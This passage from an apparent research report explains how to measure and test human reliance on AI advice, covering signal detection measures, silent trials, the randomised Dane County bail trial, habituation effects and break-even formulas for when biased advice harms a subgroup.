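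The theory assumes that each case gives the person some amount of evidence for yes, and that they say yes when it exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from case to case along a bell curve, and the curve for true yes cases sits higher than the curve for true no cases. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

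d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling yes cases from no cases. A negative c means they say yes on relatively little evidence, and a positive c means they require more.

Suppose officials decide whether 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and half of them are. A model's advice changes their decisions as follows.

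| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 100 | 50 |
| Honest claimants accused | 100 | 170 |

The officials are no better at recognising fraud, and their accuracy has barely changed, but they accuse 70 more honest people. Accuracy stays almost the same only because half the claims are fraudulent. If only 5% were fraudulent, the same rates of accusing fraudulent and honest claimants would reduce accuracy from 80% to about 67%.

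*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) looked for such a shift in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI help, and others saw recommendations from GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time. The recommendations came alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence with AI support but got no recommendation.

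Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was 0.19 lower for people who saw only a recommendation than for people who had no AI, 0.21 lower for those who could also explore alternatives, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people without AI. They averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

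Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it was not necessarily harmful in their task. People without AI had a criterion of about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations moved them towards a neutral threshold. A lower threshold can also be sensible when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a treatable cancer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, and includes how serious people think errors are among the influences on how they interpret warning signs. The danger is that an organisation may change its reviewers' threshold without deciding to, and see nothing unusual in their accuracy.

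People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no measurable difference to the criterion. This is weak evidence about professionals, because the participants were volunteers solving word puzzles. Each participant also made only 20 judgements, and with so few, a person can easily have a hit rate of 0% or 100%. Z is infinite at those rates, so researchers have to adjust them before calculating d′ or c.

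### Can people tell good advice from bad?

The same formulas can describe how people respond to the advice itself. Following right advice is then a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. A high d′ means people can tell when the model is right, and a negative c means they tend to accept whatever it recommends.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. The table compares these results with the worked example and the earlier experiments. Its last two columns are approximate because they apply the formulas to average rates.

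| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, group B | 70% | 60% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Berger and colleagues | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, advice only | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanations | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Von Felten and colleagues, balanced model | 55% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
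| Von Felten and colleagues, unbalanced model | 12% | 25% | −0.50 | 0.92 |

People were poor at telling good advice from bad in all of these experiments. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, participants resisted wrong advice 72% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could often recognise it. But they also resisted right advice 70% of the time, so they seem mainly to have stuck with their first answer. Relative AI reliance must also be reasonably high before high relative self-reliance counts as evidence that people catch errors.

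Participants rejected most of the advice from von Felten's unbalanced model, but they were more likely to follow advice that was wrong than advice that was right, so d′ was negative.

A combined score can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance", which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, and the study found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

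### Estimates and written answers

Some models give an estimate instead of a yes or no. Researchers then often use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the model's figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who first puts a patient's risk at 30%, sees a model's estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, the average weight was 0.51. Their estimates moved towards the advice whether this made them more accurate or less. The weight alone doesn't show whether the advice helped, so researchers also have to compare the estimates with the truth.

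Reliance on a language model's written advice is harder to score because the advice may be partly right, and a reviewer may accept one sentence and rewrite the next. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly developed measures of reliance for tasks with fixed right answers, and mostly tested them in single sessions with people who were not experts in the task. Researchers can plant errors, as in the trials in Pakistan, so that they have known mistakes to look for. An office could do the same in a sample of its own case summaries, as long as someone removes the errors before they affect a real decision.

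## Which experiments show where reliance becomes unsafe?

Reliance on a model becomes unsafe for a group of people when decisions about them are wrong more often with its advice than without it. To find that point, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the advice, separately for each group. In a simulation, where nobody's health or liberty depends on the result, they can choose how biased the model is, but in a real court or hospital they have to study the model as it is.

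### Simulated cases with planted errors

Most of the experiments described so far tested only one or two levels of bias. They show that biased advice can do harm, but not how biased a model must be before reviewers would do better without it. For the office in the worked example, an experiment to find out could look like this:

1. Experts settle the right answer in several hundred closed cases. Each reviewer judges 100 of them, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, which is twice group B's usual share.
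2. The researchers randomly assign the office's reviewers to five arms (groups that receive different treatment). One arm gets no advice. The others get advice that is right in 95% of group A's cases and in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of group B's.
3. Half the planted errors contradict the first page of the file. The other half come to light only if the reviewer compares two documents.
4. The researchers count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals in each group, and compare each arm with the one that had no advice.
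5. A second round repeats the most informative levels of bias with less time per case, and with cases in which 10% of claimants deserve a yes instead of half.

Suppose reviewers override half of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice at every level of bias. The results for group B would then be as follows.

| Model's accuracy in group B | Errors per 100 cases with advice | Errors per 100 cases without advice |
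|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 20 |
| 80% | 18 | 20 |
| 70% | 22 | 20 |
| 60% | 26 | 20 |

The advice starts to do harm when the model's accuracy in group B falls below 75%, and the office's model is 70% accurate there. In group A, the advice would cut errors from 20 to 12 per 100, and across the usual caseload from 20 to 14, so researchers who pooled the groups would recommend the model. Real reviewers may override more advice as errors become more frequent, or they may stop paying attention, so the experiment has to test several accuracy levels instead of assuming a constant override rate.

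The sample size formula for audits also applies here. Detecting a rise in group B's errors from 20% to 26% requires about 770 of its cases in each arm, but detecting a rise from 20% to 22% requires about 6,500. So comparing two arms near the crossing point will rarely be conclusive. It is better to fit a line through all the arms and report a range that probably contains the crossing point.

Decisions by the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 40 decisions from one reviewer carry less information than 40 from different people. If each reviewer makes k decisions and the correlation between them is r, the required number grows by a factor of:

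1 + (k − 1) × r

If each reviewer makes 40 decisions and the correlation is 0.05, this factor is 2.95. That raises the 770 cases to about 2,270, which requires 57 reviewers in each arm, more than many offices employ.

The researchers should fix a stopping rule before they start. If they test the results at the halfway point and at the end, each time at 5% significance, the chance of a false alarm in a given comparison rises to about 8%. Requiring 0.5% at the halfway point and 4.8% at the end keeps that chance close to 5%. They could close an arm early if its advice is clearly harmful or clearly helpful to group B, and move the remaining reviewers to the levels in between. They have to apply the rule to group B's results separately, because the pooled figures would look good throughout.

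*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that an experiment can judge people's decisions only if it has given them enough information to identify, in principle, the best decision. A reviewer who does not know that only 10% of claimants should be approved may approve too many, and it would be wrong to blame the model. The dengue experiment described earlier had a similar flaw, because its instructions and scoring conflicted. The paper also warns against rewarding participants by one standard and evaluating them by another. If the office most wants to avoid wrongful refusals, a bonus for overall accuracy would encourage the wrong behaviour.

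*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested whether extra time helps people move away from an AI's prediction when they have the knowledge to do so. Participants predicted whether students would pass a class, and first practised on 15 students, seeing the correct answer after each one. Without such practice, the experiment might have mostly measured participants' ignorance of the task, since a reviewer who knows nothing about it will follow the model however long they have.

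Even a well-designed simulation shows where reliance becomes unsafe only under its own conditions. Researchers have to plant errors often, or they would need far more cases, and people who see an error every few minutes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. That would make the model look safer than it is. But volunteers with nothing at stake may check less carefully than a doctor treating a patient. It is hard to say which effect is larger without evidence from real cases.

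### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, which medical researchers call a silent trial or shadow mode, an office runs the model on real cases but hides its advice from the people deciding them. This can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) found such faults in a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys would need surgery.

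The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. When the team ran it silently on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

Kwong and colleagues first suspected that the patients had changed, because the new ones were younger and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 on another 711 kidneys. Testing on a random fifth of the original data could not have exposed this fault, because those images had the same format as the rest.

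The team also checked the final model by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postcode. It caught at least 95% of the kidneys that needed surgery in every subgroup that had any. But the last dataset contained only six such kidneys from girls. The model caught all six, but with so few cases, it could still miss up to 39% of them in the long run, at the 95% confidence level.

Silent deployment does not solve the problem of selective labels. Kwong and colleagues counted a prediction as right if it matched what surgeons eventually did. If surgeons had operated too rarely on some children, a model that copied them would have looked accurate.

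A silent deployment also can't show how reviewers will respond to the advice, though it does limit the possibilities. For 1,000 group B cases in the worked example, suppose that experts establish the right answers and find this pattern:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 560 | 240 |
| Reviewer wrong | 140 | 60 |

Without advice, reviewers make 200 errors. If advice only ever moves them towards the model's answer, reviewers who used it perfectly would correct the 140 mistakes where the model is right and keep the 240 right answers where the model is wrong, leaving 60 errors. Those who used it as badly as possible would make 440 errors, and those who always followed it would make 300. The advice could therefore prevent up to 140 errors for group B or add up to 240, and the office needs another experiment to find out whether it will help or harm.

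A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found large differences in how researchers describe and report silent trials, and no formal guidance. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes Tikhomirov's warning that models can be unpredictable in real settings if nobody has tested them thoroughly. Some advice exists for particular fields. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats checks for bias across groups as a core requirement of ethics review at the silent trial stage, and calls for tests on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants.

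Hiding an AI model's output from clinicians during an evaluation protects patients from bad advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation of this kind in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists could not see the AI's output, which removed any risk of automation bias, and the team reviewed it afterwards. But if a model correctly identifies a cancer that a radiologist has missed, withholding its output could harm the patient. Someone outside the treating team should therefore review serious disagreements quickly, even though acting on them would let the AI slightly influence care.

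### Showing the advice at random in real cases

Researchers can learn how advice changes real decisions by showing it in some cases and hiding it in others at random. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this in bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, using the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor risk score mentioned earlier. Because that score is public, the trial is more useful as an example of how to test advice than as evidence about opaque models.

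In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff calculated a risk score for each one. The judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. It showed the person's risk of missing court, committing any new crime and committing a violent one, and recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. In every case the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers could add information about the person's circumstances.

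*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible, and this rise of 5.6 percentage points measures the recommendation's influence. The share of people who had to post cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it, so the recommendation seems to have affected which people had to pay more than it affected how many.

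It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. The judge could release someone on a promise, only for that person to miss court or commit a crime, or could demand cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly because of selective labels.

Randomisation provides a way round this. Since chance decided which cases came with advice, the share of people who would behave well if released on a promise should be the same in both halves, apart from random variation. Some of these people get released and the rest have to pay:

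share who would behave well = released and behaved well + had to pay unnecessarily

The share of people who are released and behave well and the share who pay unnecessarily add up to the same total with and without advice. So if the advice raises the first share by one percentage point, it must lower the second by one point. The calculation doesn't require knowing which individuals those were. Preliminary figures from Imai and colleagues illustrate it for new crimes.

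| | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice visible (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released on a promise, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the advice, mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points. The share released without a new crime rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail fell by the same amount. Together, the two kinds of mistake fell by about 1.7 points, which could easily be chance, because a simple 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and also accounted for each person's age and record. They found no significant change in mistakes for any of the three outcomes, overall or by race or sex.

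The method assumes that the advice affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if a judge told someone about their score and this changed what they did. The method also shows only the difference between the two halves in how many people paid unnecessarily, not the number in either half.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the score had decided every case alone. The trial didn't test this, so they could calculate only a range for each result. Even so, the score did worse than the judge. It would have led to unnecessary cash bail for more people, especially those who were not white, and to significantly more total mistakes when the outcome was violent crime. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

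Part of this result follows from the base rate. Only about 5% of the people committed a new violent crime, so any method that demands cash from more people will make more mistakes by that measure. For violent crime, the data favoured the judge over the score if an unnecessary demand for cash counts at least 0.35 times as much as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63.

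Results from small subgroups in such a trial can easily mislead. In the preliminary data, the judge demanded cash from 17 of 81 non-white women (21%) without the advice and 6 of 73 (8%) with it. Among white women, the share stayed at 21%. The advice may have helped non-white women, but a difference like this will sometimes appear by chance when researchers compare many groups. With about 77 non-white women in each half, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

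Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the full results in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They report that the advice moved decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released on a promise when the advice was visible and 58% when it was hidden. But of all people in the trial, 28% committed a new crime with the advice and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

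Griffin and colleagues suggest that the score did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk people, and that bail decisions had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even perfect advice could hardly have reduced crime. Finding no harm here is therefore poor evidence that a biased model would be harmless where decisions have more effect on outcomes, such as in treating sepsis.

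In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. Full use began four years before anyone knew the score had made no difference.

There is also a doubt about whether the trial measured the effect of full use at all. The judge in the interim data saw the score in only half of the cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that people like to decide consistently. A judge who often has to work without the score may ignore it when it is there. In one of their models, the chance of following the advice in a disagreement depends on how often the judge has seen it:

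chance of following = b + a × share of earlier cases with advice

Suppose b is 20% and a is 40%. A judge who sees the advice in half of cases follows it 40% of the time, and one who always sees it follows it 60% of the time. If following it every time would raise the use of cash bail by 10 points, the trial would measure a rise of 4 points, but showing the advice in every case would cause a rise of 6.

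The trial could also overstate the effect, because a judge who can act on only so many warnings may follow a smaller share of them when more arrive. Imai and colleagues tested whether advice in one case affected later decisions and found no sign of it. Raji and Liu object that the test only changed the order of the cases, so it could not detect an effect of the overall share of cases with advice. They simulated different arrangements with the trial's data, and the estimated effect on decisions for non-white women changed by up to a factor of ten. The simulation assumed that the judge would respond to fewer warnings as their share rose, so it shows how large the problem could be but is not evidence that this judge behaved that way.

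### Measuring what repeated use does

An experiment can randomise reviewers instead of cases, so that some always see the model's advice and others never do. This measures the effect of always seeing the advice, but it doesn't show whether that effect was there on the first day or grew with habit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these possibilities.

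Let Y(earlier, now) be the average outcome at a given time, where "earlier" is whether reviewers saw advice in all previous cases or in none, and "now" is whether they see it in the current case. Suppose accuracy in group B after several months looks like this.

| Advice in earlier cases | Advice in this case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Hidden | 80% |
| Never | Visible | 84% |
| Always | Visible | 74% |
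| Always | Hidden | 78% |

The four effects are:

global = Y(always, visible) − Y(never, hidden) = 74 − 80 = −6

immediate = Y(never, visible) − Y(never, hidden) = 84 − 80 = +4

habituation = Y(always, visible) − Y(never, visible) = 74 − 84 = −10

skilling = Y(always, hidden) − Y(never, hidden) = 78 − 80 = −2

The global effect is the result of using the model all the time compared with never using it. Habituation is the change in how a person uses advice after repeated exposure to it. The skilling effect is what earlier use does to people's unaided work, so a negative value means deskilling. The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus habituation, because Y(never, visible) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

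+4 + (−10) = −6

This pattern could easily arise in the office. Suppose that in 100 group B cases, reviewers working without the model are wrong in 14 where the model is right, and right in 24 where the model is wrong. When they first use the model, they are careful, so they correct 7 of their mistakes and give up only 3 right answers. After months of mostly good advice about group A, they accept nearly all of the model's advice, so they correct 12 mistakes but give up 18 right answers. A one-day trial would show a 4-point gain in accuracy for group B, although the model would eventually reduce accuracy for that group by 6 points.

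If advice does harm at first but habituation is positive, people are learning to use it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving them realistic training before they handle real cases. If advice helps at first but habituation is negative, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or offering advice only in cases where it is most likely to help. But these effects don't show why people's behaviour changed. Reviewers may have begun to follow the model blindly or to ignore it, and interviews may be necessary to find out.

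A trial that randomises single decisions would miss the damage in this example. Each reviewer would see advice in about half of cases. If habits grow in proportion to exposure, accuracy with visible advice would settle halfway between 84% and 74%, and unaided accuracy halfway between 80% and 78%. Both would be 79%. The trial would show no effect, while full use would lower group B's accuracy by 6 points. Hiding the advice half the time keeps automation bias from growing as much as it would in practice, and seeing advice in the other half changes how reviewers work without it.

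Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of this error for a simple model of growing automation bias. In a long trial, the estimate differs from the true global effect by:

−(1 − p) × (2m − 1) × h

Here p is the share of cases with advice, m is the share of advice that is right, and h is how much full exposure raises the chance of following it. With p = 0.5, m = 0.9 and h = 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 8 percentage points. The formula treats growing reliance as good whenever the advice is right more than half the time, because it assumes that reviewers' agreement with the advice is unrelated to whether the advice is right. Under that assumption, reviewers could never be more accurate than a model that beats chance, but the office's reviewers are more accurate than its model in group B. The formula therefore shows that randomising decisions can mislead, but it would get the direction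 of the trial's error wrong for the people most at risk.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to measure all four effects. Hospitals already use stepped wedge trials, in which different groups start a treatment at different times. The double version adds groups that stop the treatment. It needs eight groups of reviewers over four months.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
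|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in month 2 | – | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Start in month 3 | – | – | Advice | Advice |
| Start in month 4 | – | – | – | Advice |
| Stop in month 2 | Advice | – | – | – |
| Stop in month 3 | Advice | Advice | – | – |
| Stop in month 4 | Advice | Advice | Advice | – |

In month 3, the researchers can measure four effects by comparing groups of reviewers. The global effect is the difference between reviewers who have always had advice and those who have never had it. The immediate effect is the difference between those who start getting advice that month and those who have never had it. Habituation is the difference between those who start that month and those who have always had advice. The skilling effect is the difference between those who stop getting advice that month and those who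 have never had it. Because the comparisons take place in the same month, a change in workload or in the mix of cases affects both groups in each comparison. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group, so a heavier workload remained a plausible explanation for its results.

The double wedge needs many more reviewers than a trial that splits them between always and never. If its eight groups are equal in size, only the "always" and "never" groups, a quarter of the reviewers, contribute to the estimate of the global effect in month 4. The two-group trial would use all of its reviewers, so the double wedge needs four times as many for the same precision in that month. Wang and Baiocchi calculate better group sizes, with more people in the "always" and "never" groups. By their formula, a four-month double wedge then needs about three times as many reviewers as the two-group trial.

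In simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge design estimated the average global effect more accurately than randomising decisions only in large enough trials. It needed about 175 reviewers when exposure changed behaviour strongly and about 3,700 when the change was weak. A small office that wants only the global effect would do better to randomise reviewers to constant exposure or none.

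Few researchers have measured these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people used the advice more than once. Only 51 examined whether the effect of the advice changed with repeated use or lasted after the advice stopped. Half the trials had 89 decision-makers or fewer, and half asked each person for 28 decisions or fewer, which gives people little chance to form a habit. An AI tool did the initial search and screening for the review, and one of the researchers then checked the extracted data and corrected many entries. The exact counts may be slightly off, but most of the trials clearly did not examine how the effect changed or whether it lasted.

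The framework also assumes that the model stays the same during the trial and that reviewers do not influence each other. The first assumption fails for language models if the developer updates them or they adapt to the user. Researchers can prevent updates by fixing the version, but that version may be out of date when the results arrive. Colleagues who share an office will discuss a new tool, so researchers may have to randomise whole offices, which requires even more participants.

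### Limits on testing with real people

Researchers should not plant errors in advice about real patients or claimants. Real trials can therefore only observe the errors that the model makes on its own, and can't vary the size of a bias to find where it becomes harmful. Randomly hiding advice is easier to justify, because a person still decides and nobody yet knows whether the advice helps. Harvard's ethics board approved the Dane County trial, which used this design.

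That justification can disappear for one group before another. If a silent deployment shows that the model is right in 70% of group B's cases and reviewers are right in 80%, the office has good reason to expect harm to group B. It could first show reviewers the model's actual mistakes on closed cases in a simulation. A real trial involving group B would be defensible only if the reviewers overrode enough of those mistakes.

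A real trial also needs a stopping rule for each group, which is difficult when outcomes take a long time to appear. The Dane County trial followed people for two years, far too long to wait when the rule is meant to protect them. Independent experts could instead judge a random sample of decisions every month without knowing which ones came with advice. *AI as an intervention* recommends something similar for silent trials, measuring an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. Researchers have to check that the early outcome is an equally good proxy in each group.

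A trial must be large to detect a rise in errors for a small group. To detect a rise in group B's error rate from 20% to 26%, a real trial needs about 770 group B cases with advice and 770 without. If group B makes up 20% of the caseload, the trial needs 7,700 cases in total, about four times as many as in the interim bail data. If group B makes up 2%, the trial needs 77,000. Several offices could pool their cases if they use the same version of the model.

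It is still uncertain how well simulation results carry over to practice. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 206 took place in a laboratory or used written cases. An office could test this by giving the same reviewers simulated cases before a real trial. If they follow right and wrong advice about as often in both settings, the simulated crossing point becomes much more credible. If they check less carefully at work, the real model has to be more accurate than it needed to be in the simulation.

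## When does reliance do more harm than good?

Advice makes a difference only when the reviewer would have decided differently without it. It helps when the reviewer would have been wrong, the model is right and the reviewer switches to its answer. It harms when the reviewer would have been right, the model is wrong and the reviewer switches anyway. For any group of people, the change in accuracy is:

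change = (share of cases where only the model is right × how often reviewers then switch) − (share of cases where only the reviewer is right × how often reviewers then switch)

Reliance does more good than harm for a group if this figure is above zero.

### The break-even point

If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's, an office can work out both shares from two accuracy figures. Let h be the reviewers' accuracy without advice and m the model's accuracy. When the two disagree, reviewers switch to right advice at a rate r and to wrong advice at a rate w. Then:

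change = (1 − h) × m × r − h × (1 − m) × w

Berger and colleagues use an equivalent formula to explain why advice helped more in some of their ten datasets than in others. In the worked example, h is 80% for both groups. Suppose reviewers switch to correct advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 60% of the time, as in the earlier example of measuring reliance.

Group A: 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 13.3% − 2.4% = +10.9 points

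Group B: 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 9.8% − 14.4% = −4.6 points

All cases: 0.80 × 10.9 − 0.20 × 4.6 = +7.8 points

A trial that reported only the average would show accuracy rising from 80% to 87.8%, which would support using the model. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) warns that a common test of human–AI teams has the same weakness. The test is whether the team outperforms both the person and the AI across a whole dataset, so an overall gain can hide a failure in one subgroup.

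Setting the change to zero gives the accuracy at which the model breaks even:

break-even m = h × w / [h × w + (1 − h) × r] = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.14) ≈ 77%

The model is 70% accurate in group B, about 7 points below the break-even point. That point depends on the reviewers as much as on the model. The table keeps r at 70%.

| Reviewers' accuracy without advice | Break-even if they follow 60% of wrong advice | Break-even if they follow 20% |
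|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 30% |
| 80% | 77% | 53% |
| 90% | 89% | 72% |

More accurate reviewers need a more accurate model to benefit from its advice, because they make fewer mistakes for it to correct and have more correct answers that wrong advice could change. But they may also resist wrong advice more often, as the most experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment, which would lower their break-even point. If reviewers can't tell good advice from bad, r equals w, and advice helps only when the model is more accurate than they are.

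Now suppose the reviewers know that the model is weak in group B and follow its wrong advice there only 20% of the time:

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 9.8% − 4.8% = +5.0 points

Group B's accuracy would reach 85%, higher than the reviewers or the model could manage alone, but only if the reviewers kept accepting good advice. If they followed right advice less than about 34% of the time, group B would again lose accuracy. In von Felten and colleagues' study, participants given a model with an obvious leaning towards dengue followed 25% of its wrong advice and only 12% of its right advice. Those rates would lower group B's accuracy by 4.3 points, almost as much as having no warning at all. At the average rates that Berger and colleagues found, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong, group B's accuracy would hardly change. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore risky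 unless they can also check which advice is wrong.

### When some errors are worse than others

These calculations treat a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad. Suppose that half of group B's 200 cases should be approved, and that all 60 of the model's errors are wrongful refusals. The reviewers' own mistakes are split evenly between cases that should be approved and cases that should be refused.

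| Group B, 200 cases | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Advice, 60% of wrong advice followed | 43 | 6 | 49 |
| Advice, 20% of wrong advice followed | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The last row, the case in which group B gained 5 points, looks less good here. The reviewers make ten fewer errors in total, but they wrongly refuse four more people. If a wrongful refusal is more than 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful approval, the advice still does group B more harm than good. For the less careful reviewers, the advice is worth having only if a wrongful approval is at least 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. An office has to choose such a ratio before it can say whether the model is safe, and it should choose before it sees the results.

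### When people share the model's bias

Reviewers who learned their work from the same records as the model may make the same mistakes. This shrinks both terms of the formula, because the model corrects fewer of the reviewers' errors, but there are also fewer right answers that it could lead them to change.

| Share of group B's cases that both get wrong | Change if reviewers follow 60% of wrong advice | Change if they follow 20% |
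|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 points | +8.0 points |
| 6% (independent mistakes) | −4.6 points | +5.0 points |
| 20% (all the reviewers' mistakes) | −6.0 points | −2.0 points |

When careful reviewers share the model's bias, they can lose the whole benefit of using it, because they rely on it to catch their mistakes and it makes the same ones. A shared bias makes little difference to reviewers who follow most wrong advice. The overlap between reviewers' mistakes and the model's may also grow with use, as it seems to have done in the dengue experiment.

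People can also become too confident when a model uses the same evidence they do. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a test result then raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A model that has seen the same result also puts the odds at 4 to 1. A doctor who treats this as separate evidence multiplies the odds again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%, although nobody has learned anything new. If the doctor operates only when the probability is above 90%, the model's advice has led to an operation that the evidence didn't support.

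Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, advice makes decisions worse whenever the harm from misusing it exceeds the value of the information it adds. They distinguish four situations: the advice improves the person's decisions, the advice makes them worse, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, or the AI should decide by itself. Which one applies depends on how good the AI is and how much of its information the person already has.

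If the AI's information overlaps only a little with the person's, even people who ignore the overlap gain from the AI's advice. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and an office should withhold it until it improves. If the overlap is large, it is never best for the AI to assist people, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. These results assume idealised decision-makers, and a real office would find the overlap hard to measure. Still, they give a reason to prefer a model that uses information the reviewers lack, even over one that is somewhat more accurate.

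### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

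Vaccaro and colleagues found that the effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When the AI did, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

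Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the formula, because if people follow right and wrong advice equally often, their accuracy with the AI's help always falls between their accuracy alone and the AI's. The bird-watchers must therefore have been able to tell good advice from bad. Some participants in these experiments also saw how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which may have helped.

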